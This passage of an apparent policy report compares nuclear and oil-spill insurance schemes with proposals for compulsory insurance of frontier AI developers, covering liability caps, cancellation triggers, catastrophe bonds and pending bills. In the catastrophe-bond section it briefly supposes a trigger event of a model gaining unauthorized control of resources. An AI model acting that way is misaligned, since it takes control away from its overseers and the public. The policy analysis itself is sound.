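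Reactors have become safer since the 1970s. The insurers may have helped, because ANI has no competitor that could take a customer from it after an inspection. ANI's ratings also broadly agree with those of the NRC and INPO, which suggests that its engineers can tell a good plant from a bad one.

But the inspectors could also have agreed even if ANI's inspections added little. If all three sets of inspectors find the same problem, an operator might fix it because of any one of them, and the NRC can order the plant to shut down. ANI could even have rated plants accurately by following the other two.

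The timing suggests that the NRC and INPO did more than compulsory insurance to improve safety. Operators had carried the insurance for more than 20 years when a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down. After the accident, the NRC began to focus much more on severe accidents, and the utilities founded INPO. In 1988 the NRC asked each operator to search its plant for weaknesses, because earlier studies had found some that were cheap to fix.

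ANI also focused on the risks it expected to lead to claims. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that workers' routine exposure was becoming a more realistic source of losses than a major accident, and that ANI's inspections concentrated on programs to limit that exposure. This work may well have protected workers, but it did little to prevent a meltdown. An AI developer's insurer might likewise focus on copyright and privacy claims.

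INPO has had more dramatic successes. Trout describes how it once told a utility's board and the NRC about warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs as a result. Even in that case, the regulator had acted first, closing the utility's Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

Supporters of the insurance system can reply that it gave INPO some of its power. An essay on the blog aashishreddy argues that operators founded INPO partly because another operator's negligence could leave them with a bill. Today's figures show how strong that motive could be. Suppose a safeguard halves a reactor's yearly chance of causing a $5 billion accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000:

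| Who benefits from the safeguard | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| The reactor's owner, through its own retrospective premium | $24,000 |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $2.23 million |
| ANI | $250,000 |

The owner itself gains almost nothing, so the other owners have good reason to watch it. ANI's model policy gives them another, smaller reason. Part of every premium goes into a common reserve, and ANI refunds some of what is left after ten years, so one operator's accident reduces everybody's refund.

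But this motive was much weaker when the utilities founded INPO. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, and Three Mile Island cost the other owners nothing under the scheme. They had more reason to fear that another accident would turn the public and the NRC against all of them. NEIL's membership rule has probably done more than shared bills to support INPO, because an operator that left INPO could lose the property insurance that the NRC requires.

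No study can easily separate these influences. Michigan's switch to private insurance for fuel tanks allowed a comparison with Illinois and Indiana, but every American power reactor has had much the same insurers, regulator and safety body. The NRC, INPO and the insurers have also missed the same problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, although all three had monitored the plant for years.

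### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics object that the liability cap is a subsidy. Operators don't pay for harm above the cap, so nuclear power looks cheaper than it is and operators have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster shows that the harm from an accident could exceed the cap. The plant's owner has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times the American limit.

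A simple formula gives the value of the subsidy for each reactor:

yearly subsidy = yearly chance of an accident × (cost of the accident − cap)

For a $100 billion accident, the cap leaves $83.7 billion unpaid. If such an accident happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the NRC's upper target for a large early release of radiation, the subsidy is worth about $840,000 per reactor per year. At one in 19,000, it is worth $4.4 million. At the old insurers' figure of one in 400, it would be $209 million, but that figure counts all serious accidents, including ones like Three Mile Island that cost the public little.

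Published estimates of the cap's value disagree because they too depend on guesses about accidents that have hardly ever happened. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell calculated in 1990 that the cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

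Trout defends the liability cap by arguing that a company can't lose more than it owns. If the law sets the cap well above what a company could pay and requires the company to insure up to that amount, victims get more than they would without the law. Trout adds that unlimited liability would make premiums prohibitive, and that raising a very high cap further would mostly lead companies to build less rather than take more care.

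The first point is right about compensation, but the equal sharing of the bill affects incentives more than the cap does. An accident that used up all $16.3 billion would cost the owner of the failed reactor about $166 million in premiums and surcharge, and many utilities could pay much more than that. The owner's main incentive to prevent an accident is the prospect of losing the plant. At Three Mile Island, insurers paid more than four times as much for the plant as for claims by the public, and the operator bore further losses itself.

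### How far does the comparison with AI go?

| | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Owners of 95 reactors share the bill | About five developers |
| Place | A fixed site that an engineer can visit | Models run in many data centers, and thieves can copy the weights |
| Regulator | The NRC licenses reactors and can close them | No federal license |
| Pace | Reactors run for decades | Developers replace models within months |
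| Damage | Mostly regional, from radiation that instruments can detect | Possibly worldwide, with causes that are hard to trace |
| The owner's own loss | An accident can destroy the plant | The model usually survives the harm |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in its small number of companies, which is one reason Trout wants to copy much of the scheme for AI. One specialist insurer could know every frontier developer well. If five companies shared the bill for a loss, the one that caused it would pay a fifth, a much larger share than a reactor owner bears. But five companies can't spread a loss widely, and each would have to owe $3 billion to match the $15 billion that reactor owners could raise.

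The difference in the last row of the table most weakens the comparison on incentives. A utility that neglects its reactor risks losing an asset worth billions, whatever the terms of its insurance. A developer whose model helps criminals attack a hospital still has the model and can go on selling it, unless customers leave or a regulator intervenes. Insurance terms would therefore have to supply more of the incentive to be careful than they did for nuclear power.

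The licensing regulator is also hard to replace. Nuclear plants take ANI's power to suspend cover seriously because the NRC can then close them, whereas an AI developer that lost its cover today could keep operating. In 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules under an executive order meant to encourage new reactors, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. If the NRC inspects less as a result, the next few years could give a better test of what insurers achieve on their own.

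Insurers have also had a long time to learn about reactors. Only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years under the licensing process that the NRC revised in March 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. A reactor will be much the same six months after an insurer's engineer inspects it, whereas an AI developer could have replaced its model by then.

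## How do oil-spill rules turn an insurer's cancellation into a regulatory trigger?

A ship needs a certificate to use American ports, and the certificate usually depends on a guarantor promising to pay for an oil spill. If the guarantor withdraws, the ship can lose its right to trade there a month later. By contrast, when an insurer suspends a nuclear reactor's cover, the regulator still has to decide whether the plant must close.

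Congress put this scheme into the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled millions of gallons of crude oil in Alaska. The basic duty is in 33 U.S.C. 2716, and the Coast Guard's detailed rules are in 33 CFR Part 138, which CustomsMobile's *Title 33* (2026) reproduces.

### Which ships need a certificate, and for how much?

Nearly every ship over 300 gross tons needs a certificate of financial responsibility to use American ports and coastal waters. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight.) Most tankers over 100 gross tons also need one, as do most vessels of any size that transfer US-bound oil farther offshore.

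The amount depends on the ship's type and size. Under limits that took effect in March 2023, a double-hulled tanker over 3,000 gross tons needs $2,500 per ton for oil spills, or about $21.5 million if that is more. The rate for a single-hulled tanker is $4,000 per ton. A large ship needs another $300 per ton for spills of other hazardous substances. For a double-hulled tanker of 60,000 gross tons, the total is:

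60,000 × ($2,500 + $300) = $168 million

An owner of twenty such tankers also needs to prove only $168 million, because the law bases the amount on the ship with the largest liability. Apart from the higher rate for single hulls, the amount doesn't reflect how safely the owner runs its ships.

An insurer, or a parent or affiliated company with enough money, can provide the guarantee. An owner can also insure itself if it keeps enough working capital and net worth in the United States. Up to four insurers can share a guarantee, but only by percentage, not in layers where each insurer pays only after the one below has paid its limit. The U.S. Coast Guard explained in *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994) that if the first insurer in a layered arrangement went bankrupt, the others might owe nothing. A developer that built its cover from six stacked policies would not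 meet this rule.

### Thirty days' notice

Cancellation works in four steps:

1. The guarantor sends written notice to the Coast Guard and the ship's operator, giving its reason if it knows one.
2. The guarantee ends 30 days after both have received the notice. The guarantor still has to pay for any spill that begins before then.
3. If the operator has no replacement, the Coast Guard can revoke the certificate.
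4. The ship may no longer use American waters. The government must withhold its clearance to sail, and the Coast Guard can turn it away or detain it in port. The government can even seize a ship it finds there without the required guarantee.

The Coast Guard had proposed 60 days' notice for loaded tankers, but decided that 30 was enough after 23 years' experience with earlier certificates.

An operator has only about nine days of the 30-day notice period to find another guarantor, because it must apply for a new certificate at least 21 days before it needs one. Since March 30, 2026, the Coast Guard has refused to speed up urgent applications on request, according to NNPC Marine's *Changes to the Processing of Urgent Applications* (2026). An insurer that isn't already an approved guarantor could rarely help in time, because it must request approval 90 days ahead. The Coast Guard can make exceptions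 for good cause, and it can reinstate a certificate if the guarantor promptly withdraws its notice and cover never lapsed.

Anyone can look up a ship's certificate on the Coast Guard's website. The bank that lent money against the uninsured Good Luck had no such record to check.

### Claiming from the guarantor

Victims of a spill from a ship can claim directly from the guarantor. The guarantor can use any defense that the act gives the shipowner, such as that an act of war caused the spill, and can also argue that the owner caused the spill by willful misconduct. But it "may not invoke any other defense" it would have against the owner, according to section 2716, as published by FindLaw. A broken warranty, an unpaid premium or a false answer in the application therefore doesn't defeat the victims' claims. In return, the guarantor never owes more than the guaranteed amount, even when the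 owner's liability is unlimited, as it is after gross negligence.

Insurers also wanted a defense for fraud and misrepresentation, such as when an owner understated the ship's size. Daniel Sheehan, who ran the Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center, told Congress in June 1996 that the agency had refused to allow it because victims and the government needed to be sure of payment. His testimony is in *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 1997).

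The Coast Guard let guarantors rely on the tonnage in a ship's official papers, unless they knew or should have known it was wrong. It was stricter about cargo. If an insurer had charged the lower price for a ship without hazardous cargo, but the ship was carrying some, the guarantee rose automatically to the higher amount. An AI law could likewise raise the guarantee automatically if a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer told the insurer.

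Direct claims also solve the problem that voiding a developer's cover can leave its victims unpaid. If the insurer must pay them first and can then recover the money from the developer, they are protected and the developer still bears the cost, as far as it can. In the earlier example, the hospitals settled for $30 million. Leaving aside legal costs, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Cover is void | Insurer pays, then recovers |
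|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay in full | Hospitals get $30 million from the developer | Hospitals get $30 million from the insurer, and the developer repays it |
| Developer has only $10 million | Hospitals lose at least $20 million | Insurer loses at least $20 million |

Under the Oil Pollution Act, anyone who compensates a victim takes over that victim's other legal claims (U.S. Code, *Subrogation*). An AI law would also need to expressly let insurers recover from their own customers, because American courts usually don't let an insurer use a victim's claims against the company it insured.

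The willful misconduct defense would leave a gap in an AI law. In oil-spill cases, courts have sometimes inferred willful misconduct from reckless disregard of probable harm, which goes further than California's section 533. If a developer's leaders deleted the hacking test over their security team's written objections, the insurer could use the defense to refuse to pay the hospitals. A better rule would let the insurer raise misconduct only when it seeks repayment from the developer.

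### The shipowners' mutuals refuse

Most oceangoing shipowners buy liability insurance from mutuals called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Under a 1969 international convention, the clubs already gave guarantees that let victims claim against them directly, without facing policy defenses. But they refused to act as guarantors under the 1990 act. Shipowners could face unlimited liability under the act and state law, and the clubs feared that American courts would extend that liability to guarantors. The Coast Guard replied that the act clearly capped what a guarantor could owe.

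Some shipowners asked the Coast Guard to accept club membership itself as proof that they could pay. The Coast Guard refused because a club only had to reimburse what its member had already paid. If the member went bankrupt before paying, the club could owe the victims nothing.

The clubs had a near monopoly on cheap pollution cover, and people in the industry warned of a "train wreck" in which no tanker could get a certificate and oil imports stopped. The Coast Guard still required tankers to provide the new guarantees by December 28, 1994. It pointed out that the shipowners controlled the clubs and could vote to change their policy, but they didn't. That December, West of England told its members in *OPA 90* (1994) that its board still refused to accept direct claims.

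Six days before the deadline, only two independent companies, both based in Bermuda, were ready to provide the cover, according to The Royal Gazette's *Full steam ahead for Bermuda pair Shoreline and First Line*. A third scheme had just failed. Garfield (1994), in *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub*, reported that shipowners could not or would not set aside the large sums they needed to get letters of credit from banks. An AI insurer that had to pay victims first would also want security from weaker developers, and might lose their business by asking for it.

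The two Bermuda companies were enough to prevent the feared collapse. The Coast Guard had estimated in 1994 that the certificates could cost as much as $450 million a year. By 1996 it put the cost at about $70 million.

The new guarantors depended on the clubs that had refused to provide guarantees. First Line and Shoreline accepted only shipowners that already had club insurance, and the clubs went on paying pollution claims. The UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998) reports that managers from three clubs helped set up First Line's successor, SIGCo, in November 1996. Direct claims would now go to a separate company instead of the clubs. The UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/97* (1997) warned that another guarantor, Arvak, was understood to have little capital and to rely almost entirely on reinsurance.

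Insurers' refusal to cover a risk may therefore be partly a negotiating position, which a firm deadline can test. But the clubs already insured the ships against pollution for up to $500 million, so the new guarantors' promise to victims built on a large existing insurance market, which frontier AI lacks.

### Did the certificates prevent spills?

The certificates did help victims get paid. Sheehan told Congress that after a barge spilled oil off Rhode Island in January 1996, its guarantor promptly paid for the cleanup and opened a claims office. But he also said that half the cases in which the government had to use its oil-spill fund were "mystery spills" with no known culprit. Victims of an AI-assisted attack that nobody could trace to a particular model would similarly have no guarantor.

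The evidence on prevention is much weaker. Sheehan said companies were maintaining and running their fleets better, and that early statistics were beginning to confirm what his inspectors saw. But tankers had needed the new guarantees for only 18 months. The same act had also raised shipowners' liability, required plans for responding to spills, and begun to phase out single-hulled tankers.

Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011 that double hulls reduced the oil spilled in an accident by 62 percent on average for tankers and 20 percent for barges. The phase-out of single hulls lasted until 2015, so double hulls probably explain little of the improvement Sheehan described in 1996, but they contributed much more later. Large tanker spills worldwide had also fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than 10 a year in the 1980s, before the act existed.

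Nobody seems to have separated the certificates' effect from these other causes. The United States had required certificates for smaller amounts since 1971, and they did not prevent the Exxon Valdez spill. Since the required amount hardly depends on how carefully an owner operates, any effect on safety would have to come mostly from insurers' prices and inspections.

### The gap at Deepwater Horizon

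In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. A drilling rig needs a ship's certificate, but when it is at an offshore well, the higher liability for tankers applies only to oil spilled on or above the water's surface. BP's oil came from the well beneath the seabed, so separate rules for offshore facilities applied.

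Those rules could require a guarantee of at most $150 million. BP later put its total costs at about $65 billion, so the maximum guarantee would have covered about 0.2 percent of them. OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance would cover a similar share of a $200 billion AI disaster.

BP was rich enough to pay, and it waived the act's $75 million cap on damages. A small company might have gone bankrupt, leaving victims to depend on the guarantee and the federal fund, which could pay at most $1 billion per spill at the time. Victims of spills from offshore facilities also have a weaker right to direct claims, because private claimants can sue the guarantor only if the responsible company is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 33, §2716*.

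A guarantee far too small to compensate everyone harmed can still work as a trigger, because a company that loses it must stop operating. But a small guarantee also gives the insurer little reason to pay for inspections.

### A certificate for AI models

Suppose a law required a certificate for each frontier model, backed by a guarantee and enforced by a regulator like those some bills in Congress would create. The developer deletes its hacking test on March 1. The insurer finds out, and its cancellation notice reaches the developer and the regulator on March 15. The guarantee ends on April 14. Unless another insurer provides a new one, the developer then loses permission to offer the model or to train a more capable one.

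If an AI law copied the oil rules exactly, the developer could still release the untested model on April 1, during the notice period. The law could prevent this by freezing new releases as soon as the regulator receives a cancellation notice, while leaving the guarantee for existing models in force for the full 30 days.

The law would also have to define when an incident begins. An oil guarantor must pay for a spill that starts before its guarantee ends. The insurer would have to pay for the June attack on the hospitals if an AI incident begins when the developer releases the model, but the hospitals would have no guarantee if it begins with the attack. Starting at release protects victims better, but it could leave the insurer exposed for years after it had tried to withdraw.

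A ship that the Coast Guard turns away can no longer spill oil in the port. Withdrawing a model's certificate has a similar effect if the developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. But it doesn't stop people from using copies of the weights that the developer has published or that thieves have stolen.

A pause in training is easier to enforce, and OpenAI showed in August 2026 that a developer can pause large runs. The law would have to let safety and security staff keep working during the pause, since someone has to guard the weights.

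The developer might also look for a less demanding insurer. If any approved insurer could restore the certificate, the trigger would be only as strict as the most lenient of them. The regulator could at least tell any replacement insurer why the first one cancelled, so that the replacement could not claim ignorance.

### Would an insurer use this power?

An insurer might be afraid to cancel a developer's policy if canceling could shut the developer down. Anthropic's reported revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 comes to about $90 million a day. If a wrongful cancellation closed a company of that size for ten days, the company would lose about $900 million in revenue. An insurer collecting a $2 million premium would probably prefer to accept the developer's explanation than risk a lawsuit over that loss. Canceling also wouldn't protect the insurer from claims during the notice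 period.

A smaller sanction would be easier to use. Shipping guarantors can cancel cover for one ship without affecting the rest of the fleet, and an AI insurer could cancel cover for one model in the same way. The law could also protect insurers that cancel in good faith, or require them to report a weakened safety framework to the regulator without canceling. The regulator would then decide whether to stop the release, so the insurer could raise the problem without shutting down its customer.

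An insurer could also cancel for reasons unrelated to safety, such as losing its reinsurance or deciding to leave the market. The oil rules require a guarantor to give its reason but don't restrict the reason, which makes sense for a certificate that concerns only the ability to pay. Under a similar rule for AI, a careful developer could lose permission to operate because a reinsurer had changed its plans, or an insurer could threaten to give notice to raise the premium. The P&I clubs' refusal in 1994 put American oil imports at risk over a legal dispute that had nothing to do with the condition of any ship.

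The law could treat cancellations for safety reasons differently from those for commercial reasons. A notice of cancellation on safety grounds could freeze the developer's releases immediately, and the regulator could then conduct a quick review. A developer whose insurer left for commercial reasons could have 90 days to find another, the same amount of time the Coast Guard asks for to approve a new guarantor. Insurers would have some incentive to disguise a commercial decision as a safety concern, so they should face penalties for giving a false reason.

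If an AI law copied the oil rules on self-insurance, the richest developers could avoid the trigger because they would have no guarantor to give notice. A self-insured shipowner must tell the Coast Guard within five days if its net worth or working capital falls below the required amount, but these rules don't require it to report that it has become less careful.

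## Should frontier AI developers be required to carry insurance?

Nuclear reactor operators and most drivers must carry liability insurance, but no American law appears to require frontier AI developers to do so. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks and reports. According to CSIS, a July 2026 Illinois law requires developers to undergo outside audits and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

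Several proposals would make insurance compulsory or nearly so. They differ on which companies would need cover, which harms it would cover, how much cover they would need, and whether a developer would benefit from following its safety framework.

### Trout's two plans

In 2024 Trout proposed a plan based on nuclear liability law. It would create a legal category, the Critical AI Occurrence, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define it by the money lost, the kind of technical failure, the type of weapon or the damage to critical infrastructure. The company that trained the model would be liable for such an event even if it had been careful. Victims could not sue anyone else, such as a software firm that built a product on the model. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped.

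Trout suggests that raising the cap beyond about $200 billion would add little to safety, but gives no calculation for that figure. A developer would owe the same amount whether or not it had followed its safety framework, so any reward for following it would have to come from the insurer.

In 2025 Trout compared a badly designed mandate with a better one. The bad version is broad and shallow, requiring many developers and users of AI to carry perhaps $100 million of cover each, for all kinds of harm, from any insurer they like. Trout expects several surplus lines insurers to compete for this business, exclude catastrophes if the law lets them, and wait to see what losses occur before pricing carefully. Even if the law forbade those exclusions, catastrophes would be a small part of each policy. An industry insider told Trout that an insurer might at best form a working group on catastrophes,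 and at worst assign them to someone who was already busy.

The better version of an insurance requirement would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, but each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover. Insurers would need a strong financial rating and could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological, chemical and nuclear harms. Developers could not use captive insurers that cover only their parent company.

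Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell several hundred million dollars of such cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million, so the mandate would require about four times as much cover as insurers would willingly sell. Trout suggests that the government could encourage the developers to form a mutual, and that it could threaten to make insurers sell the cover jointly through a joint underwriting association. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers.

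At an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Even $200 million would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Both kinds of insurer could make cover conditional on safety practices, including practices beyond those the developer's framework promises. But governments create joint underwriting associations to make sure cover is available, so one might find it hard to refuse a careless developer.

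### Other ways to pay for a catastrophe

According to Trout, Gabriel Weil would also make insurance compulsory, but prefers cover that starts only when the developer's own assets have run out. Suppose a developer with $30 billion in assets has $20 billion of compulsory cover and causes $10 billion of harm. Under an ordinary policy with a $500 million retention, the insurer would pay $9.5 billion. Under Weil's version, the developer would pay all $10 billion. If the harm were $45 billion, the developer would pay its entire $30 billion and the insurer would pay the other $15 billion.

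Insurance that pays only when the developer has nothing left keeps moral hazard low, because the developer still risks everything it owns. However, a condition requiring the developer to follow its safety policy would be nearly useless if the penalty were loss of cover, because voiding the insurance would hurt only the victims. The insurer would have to influence the developer beforehand, through the premium or by refusing to insure it.

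Weil trusts insurers more than private verification companies. Developers that choose and pay their own verifiers could shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS, which favors licensed verifiers, replies that the government would supervise them and that an insurer relying on their work would still have its own money at risk.

CSIS itself proposes a three-layer federal backstop for catastrophes, using figures from a July 2026 report whose 37 authors include people from AIUC, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would cover any losses beyond that. If the pool held $20 billion and a disaster cost $60 billion, the government would pay $39.5 billion. Five developers sharing the pool equally would owe $4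 billion each.

CSIS would have Congress write the backstop law in advance but hold it back until there is better data on AI incidents. Congress would have to define which failures count, how large the losses must be, and who certifies the event. CSIS argues that if a private market develops on its own, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. This argument overlooks moral hazard, even though CSIS cites evidence that the federal terrorism insurance program created some.

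AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose their money, which goes toward the damage.

The coupon would have a base rate and a surcharge tied to an independent score of the developer's safety practices. The article estimates the total as follows:

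coupon = expected yearly loss + (4 to 6) × expected yearly loss

With an expected loss of 2 percent a year, the coupon is 10 to 14 percent of the money invested. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators required the bonds.

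One clear advantage of a bond over an insurance policy is that the money is already there when disaster strikes, but it is hard to define what should trigger payment. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorized control of a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might have little to do with the harm. The article suggests combining the two, so that the event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

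Investors may also demand a higher return than they do on hurricane bonds, because a disaster that cost them their bonds would probably also cause their AI shares to fall sharply. The incentive would be small at first. A surcharge that doubled a developer's $10 million payment would add $10 million, half the price of the $20 million monitoring system in the earlier example.

| Design | Who needs cover | For which harms | How much | Does keeping to a safety framework matter? |
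|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, capped liability (2024) | Frontier developers | Critical AI Occurrences | Cap not fixed | Only through the insurer's terms |
| Broad, shallow mandate | Many developers and users | Mostly everyday harms | About $100 million each | Very little |
| Narrow, deep mandate | A few frontier developers | Named catastrophes | $2 billion or more each | Through the insurer's terms, which could be stricter than the framework |
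| Cover above the developer's assets | AI developers | Losses the developer can't pay | Not fixed | Through the premium, or a refusal to insure |
| Layered backstop | Developers and insurers, then taxpayers | Certified AI catastrophes | Tens of billions, then federal money | Only if Congress makes it a condition |
| Catastrophe bonds | Developers that issue them | Events that meet the trigger | $350–500 million in total at first | Through the safety score |

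### How much could insurers pay?

Trout puts the upper limit on one company's cover at about $20 billion. This assumes that the company combines several of the largest liability and property policies, which each have limits in the low billions. Insurers would probably offer $20 billion only for a risk they know well. OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million is 1.5 percent of that amount.

If courts valued each life at $10 million, 2,000 deaths would use up the whole $20 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at about that many deaths. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital to support all their policies, including those for hurricanes and car crashes. A $200 billion loss would use up 18 percent of it.

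The richest developers can pay more than insurers can. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic had less, though Trout thought either might meet a $20 billion claim by raising money from investors. Both have grown a great deal since, but they would find it hardest to persuade investors just after a catastrophe.

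A mandate could therefore help the victims of a $2 billion disaster a good deal, though it could do very little for those of a $500 billion one. For the larger disaster, the case for compulsory insurance has to rest on prevention.

### Objections to a mandate

Insurers can't reliably price a frontier developer's risk. At the premiums mentioned earlier, 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year, an insurer breaks even before expenses if it loses the whole limit once every 10 to 17 years. The bond proposal's expected loss of 2 percent a year equals one total loss every 50 years. Neither figure is based on a record of AI catastrophes.

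Trout answers that a government agency would struggle too, because developers have nearly all the expertise. This is a fair point about knowledge, but an agency can order a developer to run a hacking test without estimating the yearly chance of a disaster, whereas an insurer has to put a figure on it. Still, an uninsured developer also acts on a guess about the risk, and it has a strong incentive to guess low.

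Large companies could turn a mandate into a formality by using captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Trout would forbid this. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if a law made OpenAI and xAI keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. If Trout is right, proof that a company can pay does little for safety, and somebody outside the company has to judge the risk.

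A mutual insurer would only partly meet that need. If five developers owned it equally, each would bear a fifth of the others' losses, so each would have reason to insist that the others be careful. But they would also share an interest in low premiums and easy standards. Trout's requirement of a strong financial rating would discourage the mutual from charging too little, because that would put its rating at risk, but the requirement would do less to prevent easy standards.

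Another worry is that a mandate would give insurers a reason to lobby for weaker liability laws. Trout cites a 2016 study of changes to American states' injury laws in the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence. Trout adds that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that lawyers for injured people lobby too. These replies apply better to an ordinary insurance market than to a mutual owned by the leading AI companies, because the mutual's owners would save money from weaker laws both as defendants and as insurers.

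A mandate might also give politicians an excuse not to regulate. Trout takes this risk seriously and doesn't claim to resolve it, but notes that private rules sometimes work better when the government threatens to step in. The nuclear and shipping schemes are encouraging because both relied on a regulator that could stop a company from operating. The risk is greater if Congress requires AI developers to carry insurance without giving a regulator that power.

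The cost could shut small developers out. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had revenue of about $100 million a year in mid-2025, so a premium of $120 million would have exceeded its revenue. Trout would apply the mandate only to companies at the frontier, or make the required amount grow with a developer's activity. Small developers would lose this protection as they caught up with the leaders, and would then need cover from a mutual owned by their rivals, which could refuse them or charge more than they could afford. The law would have to give newcomers a right to join on fair terms, but that would make it harder for the mutual to reject careless ones.

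### Insurance without liability

Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI raise a more basic problem in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), their comments on a report commissioned for California. They argue that insurance alone will not make developers pay for the harm they cause, because a company that doesn't expect to lose in court has no reason to insure. Making insurance compulsory would not fix this, because premiums would no longer reflect the risk.

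Suppose a model has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $2 billion disaster. If courts always held the developer liable, a fair premium would be $20 million. If victims could win only one case in ten, the premium would be $2 million, and the insurer would have little reason to pay for inspections. This seems a decisive objection to any plan that requires developers to carry insurance without making them liable. The liability rules now under discussion therefore matter more to adherence conditions than any clause about insurance.

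The most demanding of these proposals is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill sets no cap on damages and does not require insurance.

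The $30 million attack on the hospitals in the earlier example would qualify only if a court considered it a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If it qualified, the developer's framework would not affect whether the developer was liable or how much it owed.

Victims could collect full damages from any one of several frontier developers that contributed to a model. If a developer with few assets built on a richer company's published model and the result caused $5 billion of damage, the richer company could have to pay all of it and then try to recover a share from the other. This gives victims some of the security that insurance would. A developer that publishes its weights would also be liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by copies over the next five years, long after a typical one-year policy had ended.

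One clause of the bill voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the act. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute explains that it wants to stop developers from pushing their liability onto smaller businesses. But liability insurers also promise to indemnify and defend their customers, so the clause, read literally, would make insurance for these catastrophes unenforceable. A state that adopted the bill should add an exception for insurers, and could make insurance compulsory in the same sentence.

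Liability rules are no further along in Europe. CSIS reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in July 2025. However, a 2024 reform extended the EU's existing product liability rules to software and AI.

### The bills in Congress

Three federal bills on frontier AI were under discussion in early December 2026, and none makes compulsory insurance a main feature. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bills share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

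Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress could easily make proof of insurance a condition of that approval. A developer that lost its cover could then be unable to release a model, much as a ship that loses its guarantee can be kept out of American ports.

The FRONTIER Act would do the most to make safety frameworks usable in an insurance contract. Under the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives, large developers would have to comply with their published frameworks and justify any material change within 30 days, as in California. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for what a framework must address, which an insurer could use as a common checklist for its customers. But if those requirements only listed topics to cover, they would not stop a developer from lowering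 a safeguard.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists compulsory frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would therefore probably create more demand for insurance than either of the other two bills.

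Other proposals deal with liability more directly. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue over a dangerous design as they can over a defective toy car (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If it also overrode state liability rules, insurers could have less liability to cover.

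### Protection in return for a safety protocol

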